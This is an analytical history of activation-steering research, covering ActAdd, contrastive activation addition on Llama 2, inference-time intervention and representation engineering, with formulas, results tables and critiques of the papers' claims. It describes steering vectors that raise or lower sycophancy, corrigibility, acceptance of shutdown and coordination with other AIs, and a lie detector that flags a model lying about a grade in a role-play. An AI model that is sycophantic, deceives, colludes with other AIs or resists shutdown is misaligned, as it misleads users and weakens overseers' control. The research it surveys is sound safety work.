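In the post, the group claimed to be the first to steer with activation vectors "without using machine optimization", but they did not keep the claim in that form. In the announcement, they called the method "unusual" in needing neither gradient descent nor training data beyond the contrast pair. The summary on Leech's page describes it as the "first?" alignment method of this kind (question mark in the original). The ICLR text contains no claim to be first.

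Turner and colleagues also became more careful about claiming to have introduced activation engineering. In the fifth version's abstract, they wrote that they "introduce activation engineering". In the ICLR abstract, they introduced "a form of" it and described their contribution as unifying earlier work. They named the Plug and Play Language Models of Dathathri and colleagues as an early antecedent. In doing so, they conceded a good part of what jsteinhardt had argued in the comments.

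The words "without optimization" disappeared from the title, although the group continued to describe the method that way. The description is correct for the vector itself, but the benchmark results also depended on a layer and a coefficient that the group chose by grid search, which requires examples and a way of scoring them. The group's statement that the method requires "as few as 2 samples" counts the contrast pair but not whatever data went into the search. They do say that good settings tend to carry over from one use to another, which would reduce the need for further searches.

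### Credit to earlier and parallel work

The first preprint filled one gap that jsteinhardt had pointed out. It cites a survey of controllable text generation and work on guided decoding and trained prompts, none of which had been a focus of the post. It cites less work on image models than the post did, keeping Larsen and White but dropping Goh and Upchurch. It does not cite Suau and colleagues, who had steered GPT-2 without optimisation in 2020. The discussion section cites the 2022 paper on promoting concepts in the vocabulary space for its account of how MLPs work, but does not mention that paper's toxicity experiment, the nearest thing to a counterexample to the May claim. The related-work section of the ICLR text does not describe the experiment either.

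Subramani and colleagues received more credit. The abstracts of both the fifth version and the ICLR text cite their paper for the term "steering vector". In the ICLR text, Turner and colleagues credit it with near-perfect recovery of sentences and with changing the style of text, but object that its method needs gradient descent for every new vector. The objection is right for the vectors of individual sentences, but it does not address the sentiment offset, the part of the earlier work that most resembles activation addition.

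The description of inference-time intervention (ITI) changed more. ITI is a method from Harvard that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads to make a model more truthful. In the first preprint, the group calls it "prior work". In the ICLR text, they write that Li and colleagues developed a similar method "independently of our work". Both descriptions are accurate, because the ITI paper appeared in June 2023, after the post and before the preprint. The group then notes that ITI adds the same vector at every position and needs dozens of examples, while activation addition changes only some positions and can work from one pair.

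They also list activation addition and ITI in the same row of a table of steering techniques, the row for vectors that come from differences between prompt pairs. ITI fits there only loosely, because it uses trained probes to decide where to intervene. But by grouping the two, they no longer present activation addition as the only method that computes its vectors directly.

Zou and colleagues set out representation engineering, a broader programme, in October 2023, too late to be included in the first preprint. In the ICLR text, Turner and colleagues write that it "followed our work" and produced a range of techniques for deriving steering vectors. They say the same of "in-context vectors", a related method from later in 2023. "Followed" is correct about the dates, but it could suggest that the later researchers built on the post, and Turner and colleagues offer no evidence of that. Their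 comparison with representation engineering is also less detailed than the one with ITI. They note that they steer different models on different tasks, which does not help readers choose between the techniques. Hendrycks, a co-author of the representation engineering paper, had made a similar complaint about the post's footnote on task vectors.

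## From forum posts to a peer-reviewed paper on Llama 2

In the summer of 2023, while Turner and his colleagues were turning their post into a preprint, Nina Rimsky (later Nina Panickssery) developed a version of the method that averages over many contrast pairs. She was in the MATS training programme, mentored by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and posted her experiments on LessWrong as she went. This work became contrastive activation addition (CAA), which appeared as a preprint in December 2023 and at ACL, a major conference on language processing, in August 2024.

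### Rimsky's posts on Llama models

In *Activation adding experiments with llama-7b*, Rimsky began by running Meta's first LLaMA model on a single "mixing" prompt. She took the attention values from one layer and added a multiple of them at the same layer of another run. With "I am vegan, I like animals, I like nature" mixed in, the model gave a veggie burger as its favourite food. With "Baguettes, Cheese, Croissants", it gave Paris as the capital of Germany. Negative multiples often pushed the text in the opposite direction. She did not yet contrast one prompt with another or average over many, and she closed by asking for a reliable way to make vectors for a chosen purpose, such as honesty.

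Her answer came on 28 July 2023, in *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic had published a dataset of multiple-choice questions in which a person describes themselves and asks the model to agree or disagree with a claim. Rimsky sampled 5,000 of these and ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on each question twice, once with the sycophantic answer and once with the other. Her steering vector was the average difference between the two runs in the residual stream, taken at the last token and at layer 29 of 32. She then tested the vector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding the vector made the model's answers less truthful, and subtracting it made them more truthful. When asked where fortune cookies come from, the model answered "of course,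 China" with the vector added and called the origin a mystery with it subtracted.

Rimsky took this as a sign that flattering someone's opinions and repeating popular falsehoods share a cause inside the model. That is plausible, but the vector had a weaker effect on questions written to elicit sycophancy than on TruthfulQA, which is odd for a vector made from sycophancy data. Several of the answers with the vector added also contain "of course", so part of the effect may have been a more confident tone.

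On 9 August she moved to the chat version of the model, which Meta had trained with human feedback. In *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, she added the vector at every token the model generated, and the model responded favorably to a proposal to eat only dessert at all meals. A commenter asked how the unsteered model scored, and a further test showed that subtracting the vector had a much smaller effect than adding it. Subtracting it also sometimes made the model disagreeable as well as less sycophantic, which caused factual errors. The problem persisted. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a 2026 paper that calls CAA the standard remedy for sycophancy, reports that CAA lowers accuracy when the user is right.

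A week later, in *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, Rimsky explained why she recorded activations at the answer letter. Until the letter appears, the text doesn't show whether the answer will be sycophantic. The model then usually justifies its choice, so the activations at that token hold much of the relevant information. She also projected the activations onto a plane to see which examples cluster together. Answers A and B formed separate clusters from the first layer onward, while sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers separated only around layers 10 to 15.

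LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* page lists three more of her posts from that year: one on decoding Llama 2's intermediate activations (21 July), one on using steering vectors to bring out a model's unwanted behaviour (26 August) and one comparing vectors from the base and chat models (28 October). The paper also covers the subjects of the August and October posts.

### The formula and what averaging removes

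*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), by Rimsky, Nick Gabrieli, Julian Schulz, Meg Tong, Hubinger and Turner, gives the method its final form. Take *n* questions *q*ᵢ, each with an answer letter *s*ᵢ that shows the behaviour and a letter *t*ᵢ that does not. Let *a*(*q*, *s*) be the residual stream at the answer letter, at the chosen layer. The steering vector is

*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*a*(*q*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) − *a*(*q*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)]

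and at every position *j* after the user's prompt, including each new token, the stream becomes

*h*ⱼ ← *h*ⱼ + *c* · *v*

with a positive *c* to strengthen the behaviour and a negative one to weaken it.

Activation addition needs one pair of short prompts, which may differ in length and wording, and it keeps a separate activation difference for each token position. CAA needs a labelled dataset, but it produces a single vector, and the two texts in each pair need no padding because they differ only in the final letter.

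The two methods also add their vectors in different places. Activation addition usually alters a few positions at the front of the prompt, while CAA acts directly on every token of the reply. GPT-2-XL had still produced coherent text at a coefficient of 2,000 because most of its positions were untouched, but Rimsky and colleagues note that adding a vector to every token limits how strong it can be before the text degrades. They suggest targeting fewer tokens in future.

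Averaging helps cancel out accidental differences between the two texts, the most obvious being the answer letter. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first for sycophancy (1 for a sycophantic answer, −1 for the other) and the second for the letter (3 for A, −3 for B).

| Pair | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answer is A | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (2, 6) |
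| Sycophantic answer is B | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (2, −6) |
| Average | | | (2, 0) |

Either pair alone gives a vector that mostly represents the answer letter. Averaging the pairs' vectors cancels the letter's effect and leaves the sycophancy, provided that each letter is the sycophantic answer equally often. If A were the sycophantic answer in 60 per cent of pairs, the second number would average 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2, and the vector would also push the model towards A. Rimsky had seen something similar in August, when her sycophancy vector made models more likely to pick A in neutral choices. Such an imbalance is one possible cause.

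Differences that vary at random from pair to pair shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n*. Random variation of size 4 in a single pair falls to about 0.13 in the average of 1,000 pairs. Averaging doesn't remove anything that always accompanies the behaviour, however. If answers that refuse to flatter are also more disagreeable, disagreeableness stays in the vector.

The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, μ₊ − μ₋, so CAA computes the mean-difference vector that White had used for smiles. Pairing affects only which examples go into the two averages. In the comments on *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, Turner pointed to experiments by Liu and colleagues in which unmatched examples also worked.

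### Seven behaviours in multiple choice and free text

The team tested seven behaviours on the chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They built each vector from 290 to 1,000 pairs, with the fewest for corrigibility (the willingness to be corrected) and the most for hallucination and sycophancy, and kept 50 other questions for testing. They generated their own datasets for hallucination and refusal. The label "survival instinct" is misleading, because a high score means that the model accepts being shut down. With that vector added, the model wrote that users should feel free to unplug it.

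In the multiple-choice test, the score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. For the open-ended test, the team removed the options, let the model reply freely and had GPT-4 rate the behaviour from 0 to 10. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, steered at layer 13:

| Behaviour | Choice, *c* = −1 | 0 | +1 | Free text, *c* = −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
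| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Acceptance of shutdown | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

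Subtracting a vector lowered the multiple-choice score for every behaviour, and adding it raised the score for five of the seven. The free-text results matter more, because a vector made from answer letters might have affected only the choice of letter. Adding the vector raised GPT-4's ratings of the free-text answers for six of the seven behaviours. The increase was large for immediate reward and corrigibility but only a fraction of a point for several others, and the refusal rating did not change. For sycophancy, the behaviour the work began with, adding the vector made the model less likely to choose the sycophantic letter but more sycophantic in free text. Rimsky and colleagues checked a sample of GPT-4's ratings by hand, and these matched their own.

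They also found that a vector from layer 13 works when added at other layers, until its effect drops steeply around layer 17. Vectors from the base model also steer the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15, so Meta's training with human feedback seems to have left much of these directions in place.

### Finetuning and prompting

The comparison with finetuning began in a comment thread on *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Turner praised the reduction in sycophancy, which he said went beyond what Meta's finetuning had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt asked how Turner knew that finetuning couldn't do the same, since Meta had probably not trained against obvious sycophancy. Turner expected the two to stack, so that steering would still help after finetuning.

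He reported a first test in *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, the forum announcement of 2 January 2024. The unsteered model gave sycophantic replies 8 per cent of the time. Adding the vector raised this to 22 per cent, finetuning on the same data raised it to 12.5 per cent, and doing both raised it to 32.5 per cent. Subtracting the vector lowered the rate to 1 per cent and finetuning to reduce sycophancy lowered it to 2 per cent, and these rates were too low to show whether the two effects stack. A commenter concluded that Greenblatt had been right about reducing sycophancy. Turner replied that his prediction had been about stacking and that these data did not refute it. Both statements are fair, but people cared about reducing sycophancy, and the test could not show whether the methods stack for that use.

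The arXiv version of July 2024 extends the comparison to all seven behaviours, and finetuning does better in it than the announcement suggested. In free text, finetuning alone raised the rating more than the vector alone for five behaviours, including corrigibility (6.49 against 4.70) and acceptance of shutdown (8.86 against 5.66), and lowered it more for four. The team kept the steering coefficient at 1, however, and a larger one might have closed some gaps. Adding steering to a finetuned model moved the rating further in the intended direction in seven of fourteen cases. In the most striking case, adding the vector to a model finetuned to prefer long-term reward raised its score for short-sightedness from 0.92 to 6.00.

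Steering beat finetuning on sycophancy because the finetuning failed. The model finetuned to be sycophantic chose the sycophantic answer on only 44 per cent of test questions, and its free-text rating was zero. In January, Turner had reported over 95 per cent for the finetuned models. Rimsky and colleagues say that they did not tune the training settings and that accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on most test sets, but their own figures show this for only six of fourteen.

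The team similarly revised its comparison with prompting. For the announcement, it had put a few example answers into the prompt, and commenters noticed that on the 13-billion-parameter model, sycophantic examples increased sycophancy more than the vector did. Examples of honest answers also increased it, so this was not a fair test of prompting. One team member agreed that the prompts were poorly suited to the purpose and regretted using a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asked for honesty throughout.

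The later version uses system prompts for and against each behaviour, such as "You think for yourself and are always truthful." Rimsky and colleagues report that steering has an effect beyond these prompts, but concede that better prompts might work equally well. They cite as an advantage of CAA that it requires no search for a good prompt. However, it does require collecting hundreds of labelled questions and searching for a layer and a coefficient.

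### The effect on general knowledge

The team tested whether steering damages a model's knowledge by giving the 13-billion-parameter model questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, with two answer options each. Without steering, the model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. This average ranged from 0.59 to 0.65 when vectors were added and from 0.57 to 0.64 when they were subtracted.

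Rimsky and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. But guessing between two options would score 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance, and subtracting the hallucination vector removed 0.06 of that margin. Probabilities can also fall because a model has become less certain while still preferring the right answer. Accuracy figures would have shown whether the model was less certain or wrong more often. On TruthfulQA, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the score from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the score to 0.57. Rimsky's first finding therefore held up on a larger chat model, though the effect was small.

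### What separates the two papers

Turner is the only person named on both papers. By his own account, he supplied the original idea of activation addition and organised the writing, while Rimsky thought of using a dataset of contrast pairs, wrote the first code and ran most of the experiments. The official record lists her first, under the name Rimsky, although LessWrong now shows her posts under Panickssery.

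The first ActAdd preprint was mostly about steering the topic and sentiment of text from GPT-2-XL, a model unsuitable as an assistant by 2023. The CAA paper steered a then-current chat model on traits that worry safety researchers, tested the effects on held-out questions, and compared steering with the two methods developers ordinarily use. By late 2024, the ActAdd paper also included modern models and comparisons with other methods, which often outperformed ActAdd.

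Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) presented the work in Bangkok, and the ACL record lists an Outstanding Paper Award and a second award in the area of ethics, bias and fairness. The awards show that the conference rated the paper well above the bar for acceptance. The stronger evaluation may explain this success, but the record includes no referees' reports to confirm it, and the two papers went to different conferences, whose referees had different submissions to compare them with. The published versions also do not show whether the better baselines of July 2024 came from the referees, the commenters or the team itself, or who prompted the small change in the abstract from "an innovative method" on arXiv to "a method" in the proceedings.

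Forum posts were evidently acceptable as sources. The paper's last arXiv version, dated a month before the conference, cites two by Rimsky and a third on the growth of the residual stream. For activation addition, however, it cites the August 2023 preprint instead of the May post.

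## Inference-time intervention and representation engineering in the same year

Two academic teams also published ways of steering language models through their activations in 2023. Inference-time intervention (ITI) came from Harvard in June, a few weeks after the May post. Representation engineering (RepE) came in October from several universities and the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. Both teams made truthfulness their main test, and both cite the forum group. They also ran several comparisons that the post lacked, and some of the results are relevant to the argument in the post's comments.

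### How ITI chooses where to intervene

A language model learns to imitate its training text, so it may repeat a popular misconception even if its activations distinguish the misconception from the truth. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models give the true answer in such cases. They worked mainly with TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 misleading questions, each with several true and several false answers. Rimsky tested her sycophancy vector on the same collection the following month. The Harvard team turned the collection into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false.

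ITI changes the outputs of attention heads. LLaMA-7B, the main model in the experiments, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head produces 128 numbers at every position. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the labelled pairs and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on pairs held back from training.
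3. Rank the heads by this accuracy and keep the best *K*.
4. For each of these heads, find a direction that leads from false answers to true ones, and measure how much the head's output normally varies along it.
5. While the model answers a new question, shift the output of each chosen head along its direction, and do so again for every new token.

Many of the probes did no better than chance. The best one, for the 18th head in the 14th layer, was right 83.3 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues give 50 per cent as the score for guessing, but TruthfulQA has about 4.1 false answers per question and 3.2 true ones, so a probe that always chose "false" would score about 56 per cent, still far below the best probe.

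The team reported a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probes and that of the model's own answers, and took it as evidence that LLaMA-7B contains more information about truth than its answers reflect. The comparison is loose because a probe classifies answers that someone else wrote, while the model has to generate its own. Some gap would be likely even in a model that used all the information it had.

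With the intervention, the attention part of a layer becomes

*x* ← *x* + Σ *Q*ₕ (*z*ₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

The sum runs over the heads in the layer. *z*ₕ is the normal output of head *h*, and *Q*ₕ is the matrix of weights that turns this output into a contribution to the residual stream. The direction θₕ has length 1, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α is the strength of the intervention, which is the same for all heads. For heads outside the best *K*, θₕ is zero.

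Multiplying by σₕ scales the shift to each head's usual range. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in one head and 0.5 in another, an α of 15 shifts them by 1.5 and 7.5. After trying a range of values, the team chose *K* = 48 and α = 15, which shifted fewer than 5 per cent of the heads, each by 15 standard deviations, well outside its normal range. The May group had also found that GPT-2-XL tolerates very large additions at a few positions. The explanation may be similar, since most of the network still receives ordinary input.

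The shift α σₕ θₕ is the same for every question. In each layer, the shifts to the chosen heads therefore add up to one constant vector, α Σ *Q*ₕ σₕ θₕ, which can be stored as a bias and adds almost no running time. In the terms used for the May post, ITI adds a steering vector to the residual stream between attention and the MLP in every layer that contains a chosen head.

### Averages against trained directions

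Two obvious candidates for θₕ are the direction the probe learned for separating true answers from false ones and the vector from the average output on false answers to the average on true ones, which the paper calls "mass mean shift". Li and colleagues compared these with a random direction and with one from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels, using only the fact that the two answers in a pair cannot both be true. They searched for the best α for each direction separately.

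TruthfulQA's main score for written answers is the share that are true multiplied by the share that are informative, because a model could otherwise get full marks by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Two finetuned versions of GPT-3 did the judging. These are the results for LLaMA-7B in 2023:

| Direction | α | True × informative | True | Change in predictions (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
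| None | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 0.06 |
| Probe | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

The last column shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the May group had also used, measured here on ordinary web text. The random direction had almost no effect, which agrees with the group's test of a random vector on GPT-2-XL. The mean difference gained 11.8 points over the unsteered model, nearly three times the probe's gain.

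The direction that best separates the two kinds of answer is worse at steering than the mean difference, likely because a classifier gives little weight to noisy components. Suppose a head's output had only two independent numbers, both higher by 2 on average for true answers, with variances of 1 and 100. The best linear classifier would divide each difference by its variance, which gives the direction (2, 0.02), while the mean difference is (2, 2). A shift along the classifier's direction would barely change the second number, which would weaken the steering if later layers use that number.

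This result bears on jsteinhardt's remark that averaging is more or less one step of gradient descent. A probe's first training step does point along the mean difference, but Li and colleagues used fully trained probes, whose directions had very different effects from the mean difference. The May group had no such data. The experiment makes the group's preference for simple subtraction look better, although subtracting one prompt from another gives a much noisier estimate than averaging over thousands of answers.

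### The doubled score on Alpaca

In the paper's abstract, the team reports that ITI raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA finetuned to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. These figures are in fact the combined score. The share of true answers alone rose from 32.7 to 66.6 per cent, so for Alpaca the distinction hardly matters. For Vicuna, another finetuned LLaMA, it does:

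| | Alpaca | Alpaca with ITI | Vicuna | Vicuna with ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True × informative | 32.5% | 65.1% | 51.5% | 74.0% |
| True | 32.7% | 66.6% | 55.6% | 88.6% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 27.8% | 31.9% | 33.3% | 38.9% |
| Cross-entropy on web text | 2.56 | 2.92 | 2.63 | 3.36 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of informative answers. It fell from about 93 to 84 per cent for Vicuna, so part of the gain in truthfulness came from answers that told the user less.

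The multiple-choice figures come from a different test, in which the model counts as correct if it gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. ITI improved these figures by only four to six points, a far smaller change than it made to the answers the models wrote themselves.

Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity. With natural logarithms, which are usual here, a cross-entropy rise of 0.36 multiplies Alpaca's perplexity by about 1.4, and a rise of 0.73 roughly doubles Vicuna's. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe the increases as relatively low. The wedding vector at its best layers had left GPT-2-XL's perplexity on unrelated text almost unchanged, though it was also meant to produce a much smaller change in the model's behavior.

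The team compared ITI with other methods on plain LLaMA-7B, using only 5 per cent of TruthfulQA's questions to prepare each one. Finetuning on these questions raised the combined score from 30.5 to 36.1 per cent, and ITI raised it to 43.5. Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before the new question, did better than ITI, reaching 49.5. Adding ITI to the prompt gave a modest further gain, to 51.4. Readers of the May post had asked for this kind of comparison.

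The paper says ITI needs at least 40 samples, but these samples are questions that, with their reference answers, provide about 300 labelled pairs. For Alpaca and Vicuna, the team used half of TruthfulQA to find the directions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. No model was tested on a question used to find its directions, but both halves contain the same kind of questions.

The results for LLaMA-7B also contain an unexplained discrepancy. With ITI, 45.1 per cent of the model's answers are true in the comparison of directions, but an appendix gives 54.5 per cent, also from tests on alternate halves. Small differences between the team's figures are therefore weak evidence.

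### When a truthful model stops being helpful

As α increases, the combined score rises to a peak and then falls. Beyond the peak, the model increasingly answers "I have no comment", which the judges count as true. The appendix lists all the answers from LLaMA-7B. Among the 13 questions about advertising, ITI turned six false answers into true ones and two true answers into false ones.

When asked what Red Bull gives you, the unsteered model repeated the slogan about wings, while the model steered with ITI called the drink "a caffeine-containing beverage". When asked which company lets you save money and live better, the unsteered model named AAA and the steered model declined to comment. The steered model did worse when asked which cigarettes doctors recommend. It wrote that smokers should use "the least harmful brand available", whereas the unsteered model answered that doctors recommend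 quitting. The directions evidently encode some caution about confident claims, in addition to whatever they encode about truth.

Li and colleagues also tested the directions from TruthfulQA, without further adjustment, on two other sets of questions. Accuracy measured how often the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. It rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent on TriviaQA. The Natural Questions result was still barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The team wrote that ITI alone comes nowhere near ensuring truthful answers.

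### "Hand-selected" steering vectors

The paper's short section on related work makes several of the comparisons that Hendrycks and jsteinhardt had wanted from the May post. Li and colleagues trace the idea of perturbing activations to Plug and Play Language Models, by Dathathri and colleagues, and contrast their method with edits to weights, including the task vectors of Ilharco and colleagues. They also write that steering vectors, "both trained and hand-selected", can be used for style transfer. For this they cite an earlier paper by Subramani and colleagues, who trained their vectors, together with the May post, which used hand-selected ones.

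"Hand-selected" describes the prompts more accurately than the vectors, which GPT-2-XL computes. "Style transfer" is narrower than the group's earlier claims, since the wedding vector changes the subject of a text, but the group had worried that its vectors might affect little besides style. The Harvard team did not test activation addition in its experiments.

The reference list entry for the post consists of five names, the year and the title. It lists Monte MacDiarmid as "M, M.", much as the forum does, and misspells Thiergart. It has no link and does not name a forum, so a reader could not tell that it refers to a forum post. The team was not hiding such sources, since another entry in the same list names the Alignment Forum.

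The current text does not show whether the citation was there in June, because authors can replace a paper on arXiv. The form of the reference suggests an early date, since someone adding it after 20 August would more likely have cited the group's new preprint, which has a longer list of authors. The two teams also had advisers in common, as both thank Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. This overlap is consistent with the ActAdd paper's later description of ITI as similar but independent work, but it neither proves nor disproves that the work was independent.

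### Reading a concept from a model's activations

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) had a wider aim, presenting RepE as a programme for studying neural networks from the top down. Most research on how models work tries to explain them through neurons and the circuits that connect them. Zou and colleagues compared this to the view in neuroscience that thought results from connections between individual cells, and preferred a rival view that looks for patterns across whole populations of cells. The Center for AI Safety's summary for general readers, also titled *Representation Engineering*, compares the approach to an MRI scan.

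RepE has two parts, which *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, treats as successive steps. Representation reading finds a direction for a concept, and representation control uses it to change the model's behaviour. The standard reading method is linear artificial tomography (LAT), and for honesty it works like this:

1. Take a set of true statements. Have the model process each one under an instruction to be honest and again under an instruction to be dishonest.
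2. Record the activations at each token of the response in both runs.
3. Subtract the dishonest activations from the honest ones, pair by pair.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences and keep the first component, which is the "reading vector".

PCA subtracts the average from a set of vectors, then finds the axis along which they vary most. If honesty contributes the same amount to every difference vector, subtracting the average removes the contribution the researchers want to find. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference vector.

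Suppose four differences are (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1), where the first number is due to honesty and the second is accidental. Their average is (2, 0). Without any reversal, PCA would subtract that average and find variation only in the second number. Reversing the second and fourth differences gives (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). The average is now zero and the variance is 4 in the first number and 1 in the second, so the first component is the honesty axis. When the shared part is larger than the accidental variation, as here, the reading vector points along the mean-difference vector or close to it.

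For a new text, the dot product between the reading vector and the activations gives a score for honesty. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough to find the vector. Zou and colleagues call the procedure unsupervised because it does not need labelled answers. The PCA itself does not, but in the tests on truthfulness they used some labelled examples to decide which end of the axis meant "true" and which layer worked best. For honesty, the researcher already knows which of the two instructions produced each run.

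### What the honesty score detects

The honesty vector distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on new examples more than 90 per cent of the time. The team built a simple lie detector from the scores in the middle 20 layers. In one test, the model played a student who had thrown away the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade. It first gave its real grade, a D-. When told that it had to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and the detector gave a stronger signal.

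The detector also reacted to parts of the honest answer, including a phrase where the model considered the temptation to "say that I did better". Zou and colleagues concluded that it picks up thoughts about lying as well as lies. A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in a sentence where the model refused to do so. A direction can be reliably connected with a subject without representing what the model intends to do about it, an ambiguity the May group had also found in its vector about people getting hurt.

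On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the team used LAT to score each option for truth and chose the highest. It compared this with the usual test, which takes the option the model finds most probable, and with a prompt that asks the model how true each option is. The accuracies for the chat versions of Llama 2 in 2023 were:

| Model size | Most probable option | Asking the model | LAT, three sets of examples |
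|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

For the two larger models, a good part of the improvement came from asking them whether an answer was true instead of measuring how probable it was as text. Asking barely helped the smallest model, while LAT raised its accuracy by more than 20 points.

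Zou and colleagues attributed the low scores in the usual test largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gave answers that contradicted its internal concept of truth. Their data do not establish this. A model may assign a popular misconception high probability because people often write it, and a researcher may be able to detect from the activations that it is false even if the model did not use that information and decide to lie. Li and colleagues, who had found a comparable gap, made no claim about what their intervention does to the model's internal representations.

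### Three ways of controlling the model

A reading vector can steer a model in the same way as any other steering vector. Zou and colleagues add it to the activations or subtract it, and they also use two other operations. One pushes the activations further in whichever direction they already lean. Another removes the component along the vector altogether:

*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *v* / |*v*|²) *v*

A reading vector is the same for every input, so the team suspected that it might be a weak means of control. They proposed "contrast vectors", a method that computes a new vector for each question. The method runs the model on two prompts containing the question, one asking for a truthful answer and one for an untruthful answer, and adds the difference between their activations to the run that produces the reply. When changing several layers, it starts with the earliest and computes each difference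 only after making the previous change, because a change in one layer alters all the later ones.

This method is the closest in the paper to activation addition. Both subtract the activations on one prompt from those on another, and neither needs training. The main difference is that both prompts here include the user's question, so the vector can depend on what the question is about. Each answer takes more than three times the usual computation.

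Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves this cost into training. It adds small trainable matrices to the model's attention weights and adjusts them until the model's activations *r* match a target:

target = *h* + α · (contrast vector) + β · (reading vector)

The loss is the distance between *r* and the target at the positions of the response. "Low-rank" means that each added matrix is the product of two thin ones. A rank-8 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, for example, has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, the changes can be merged into the weights, so the model runs at its normal speed. LoRRA combines the two approaches that commenters on the May post had argued about, since it uses differences in activations to decide how to edit the weights.

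### Activation addition as a baseline

Zou and colleagues tested all these methods, including activation addition, on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Their version of activation addition takes the difference between the activations at the last token of the truthful and untruthful prompts. They report that it did better than the original implementation, but they give no score for the original.

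| Method | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | Gain | Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | – | 35.9% | – |
| ActAdd variant | 33.7% | 2.7 | 38.8% | 2.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 3.1 | 42.4% | 6.5 |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 11.3 | 47.5% | 11.6 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 16.9 | 54.0% | 18.1 |

The contrast vector's gain of 18.1 points is the paper's main result, which the team claimed was the best on this test at the time. The ActAdd variant came last among the steering methods, but on the smaller model it was only 0.4 points behind the reading vector, so replacing one pair of prompts with PCA over a whole dataset helped little there. The contrast vectors helped much more. They are also simple differences between prompts, but those prompts include the question. Activation addition seems to have done worse on this test more because its vector was too general than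 because it came from too few examples.

Zou and colleagues took the examples for the reading vectors and for LoRRA from Alpaca's instruction data, which has little in common with TruthfulQA. In this respect their test was harder than the one for ITI, which learned its directions from TruthfulQA's own questions. They also write that prompting the model to be truthful did not raise its score in the usual test. The contrast vectors still use such prompts, but they amplify the difference that the instruction makes inside the network, much as PreADD amplifies it in the final predictions.

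A second experiment comes even closer to the May post, although Zou and colleagues don't mention the post in connection with it. They wanted to know which kind of direction best captures utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for someone. One candidate, which they call "prompt difference", is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". They compared it on the 13-billion-parameter model with directions from PCA, from a clustering method, from averages over labelled examples and from a trained classifier, using three tests:

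- In the first, they checked how well each direction told better situations from worse ones. The classifier did best.
- In the second, they steered the model as it completed 250 unfinished scenarios and used a sentiment model to check whether the text became more positive or negative. The classifier's direction had little or no effect.
- In the third, they removed each direction from the activations and checked whether the model became worse at judging utility.

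The "Love" minus "Hate" vector did well at recognising utility and at steering, which gives some support to the May group's opening example as a means of steering. Removing the vector made no noticeable difference to the model's judgements, so the relevant information must also have been elsewhere in the model. This bears out the group's warning that a vector may steer a model well without being the model's own representation of the concept. The difference between averages was the best overall, which agrees with the Harvard team's finding, on a different model and concept, that averages steer better than trained probes.

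### Facts, quotations and text games

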